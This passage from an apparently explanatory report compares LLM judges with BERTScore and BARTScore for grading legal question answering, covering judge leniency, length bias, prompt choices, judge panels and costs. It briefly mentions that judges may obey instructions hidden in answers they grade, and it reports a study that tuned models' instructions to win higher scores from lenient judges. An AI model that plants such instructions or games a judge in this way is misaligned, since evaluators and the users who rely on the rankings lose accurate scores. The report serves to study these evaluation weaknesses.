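|---|---|
| KoBLEX judge | 0.849 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.613 |
| BLEU | 0.519 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.322 |
| Earlier faithfulness judge | 0.069 |

Two groups of annotators rated the answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.74. By the rule for rater reliability in the previous section, the highest correlation to expect with their average is about 0.92, so the judge came close to the maximum. But the annotators worked in-house, and their instructions, like the judge's, stressed full use of the provisions, so some of the agreement may come from these shared criteria. The comparison left out BERTScore and BARTScore, and the references averaged only 30 words. The 0.069 result shows that an LLM judge with unsuitable instructions can do worse than counting words.

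Judges can be lenient or strict, and the effect on a ranking can be worked out. Suppose a judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones. If two models' true shares of correct answers are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the gap between their judged scores is

$$(p_1-p_2)(1-m-f)$$

The judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two models but don't change their order, as long as $f$ and $m$ are the same for both. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions on statutes, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. The paper reports that the judge erred mainly by rejecting correct answers that were not specific enough. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. At those rates, a true gap of 8 points would shrink to about 6.5.

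The order can change when $f$ or $m$ differs between models. For example, a judge might accept 5% of model K's wrong answers but 30% of model L's because L writes longer ones. If K gets 80% of answers correct and L gets 76%, the judge scores K at 81% and L at 83%. Nagl lists a preference for long answers as a known weakness of LLM judges. Judges may also follow instructions hidden in the answers they grade, and their scores can vary between runs.

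An LLM judge can also lack legal skill even when it has the right answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' work on a Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. It gave 85 points to Bielik, a Polish model, and 90 to Claude, although the examining committee considered Claude's work much better. It also missed many legal weaknesses the committee had pointed out. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the example shows why an LLM judge needs to be tested against experts, just as BERTScore and BARTScore do.

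Prompts and model versions can change the results too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to very hard academic questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. Average accuracy was 96.5%, which is somewhat inflated because 553 of the labels came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts. The judges differed much more in the kind of error they made. The share of a judge's errors that were too generous fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and changed by up to 56.1 points with a different judge model. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency, so evaluators may be able to save money by reducing it.

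Developers can tune a model's instructions to suit a particular judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) automatically optimized the instructions for models answering legal exam questions, which raised the scores the judges gave them. Feedback from a lenient judge led to larger and more consistent gains than feedback from a strict one. If only one of the ranked models has been tuned this way, the ranking partly reflects the tuning.

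The evaluator should use a fixed version of the judge, save all the answers, and grade every model again if the judge or the prompt changes. Each new version can first be tested on 50 or 100 answers that experts have already marked. The evaluator can also use several judges instead of one. Badshah and Sajjad use two cheaper judges and call a third only when those two disagree. This combination agreed with people better than any single judge in all 16 of their comparisons. The judges should preferably come from companies whose models aren't in the ranking. In *NitiBench+*, the seven highest-ranked models come from the same three companies as the judges. Those models may well be the best, but the grades alone can't rule out that the judges favor models from their own companies.

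Scoring five models on 100 questions takes 500 calls with one judge and 1,500 with a panel of three. Lee and colleagues spent about $185 on GPT-4o for all their experiments and evaluations.

### Where BERTScore and BARTScore suffice

BERTScore and BARTScore remain much cheaper than a judge for many thousands of answers. They give the same score every time if the software, scoring model and settings stay the same, and no provider can change or withdraw a scoring model that the evaluator has downloaded. Both can run on the evaluator's own computer, which matters for a law firm or tax office with confidential questions. But in Nagl's comparison of grading methods against eight requirements for legal answers, similarity to a reference at least partly met only two, reliability and scale.

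Those two are enough for some jobs, such as sorting answers by score to find failed outputs or checking a system after an update. To check an update, the evaluator scores the new answers against the old ones and reads those with the lowest scores. This shows where the wording changed most, but a changed threshold in an otherwise identical answer would go unnoticed, so the evaluator should also run the figure check.

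The metrics can also help shorten a long list of candidate models before experts begin rating. BERTScore ranked the two weakest models last in the Chinese court-document study, but it ranked a very weak model second on the Greek exams. It therefore makes sense to read ten answers from each low-scoring model before dropping it, without treating a high score as a reason to keep a model.

BERTScore and BARTScore suit texts like those in their original tests, such as translations and one-sentence paraphrases. For example, a tax office can use BERTScore to sort a model's plain-language versions of standard letters for review by how close they stay to the approved wording, but someone still has to check the amounts and deadlines.
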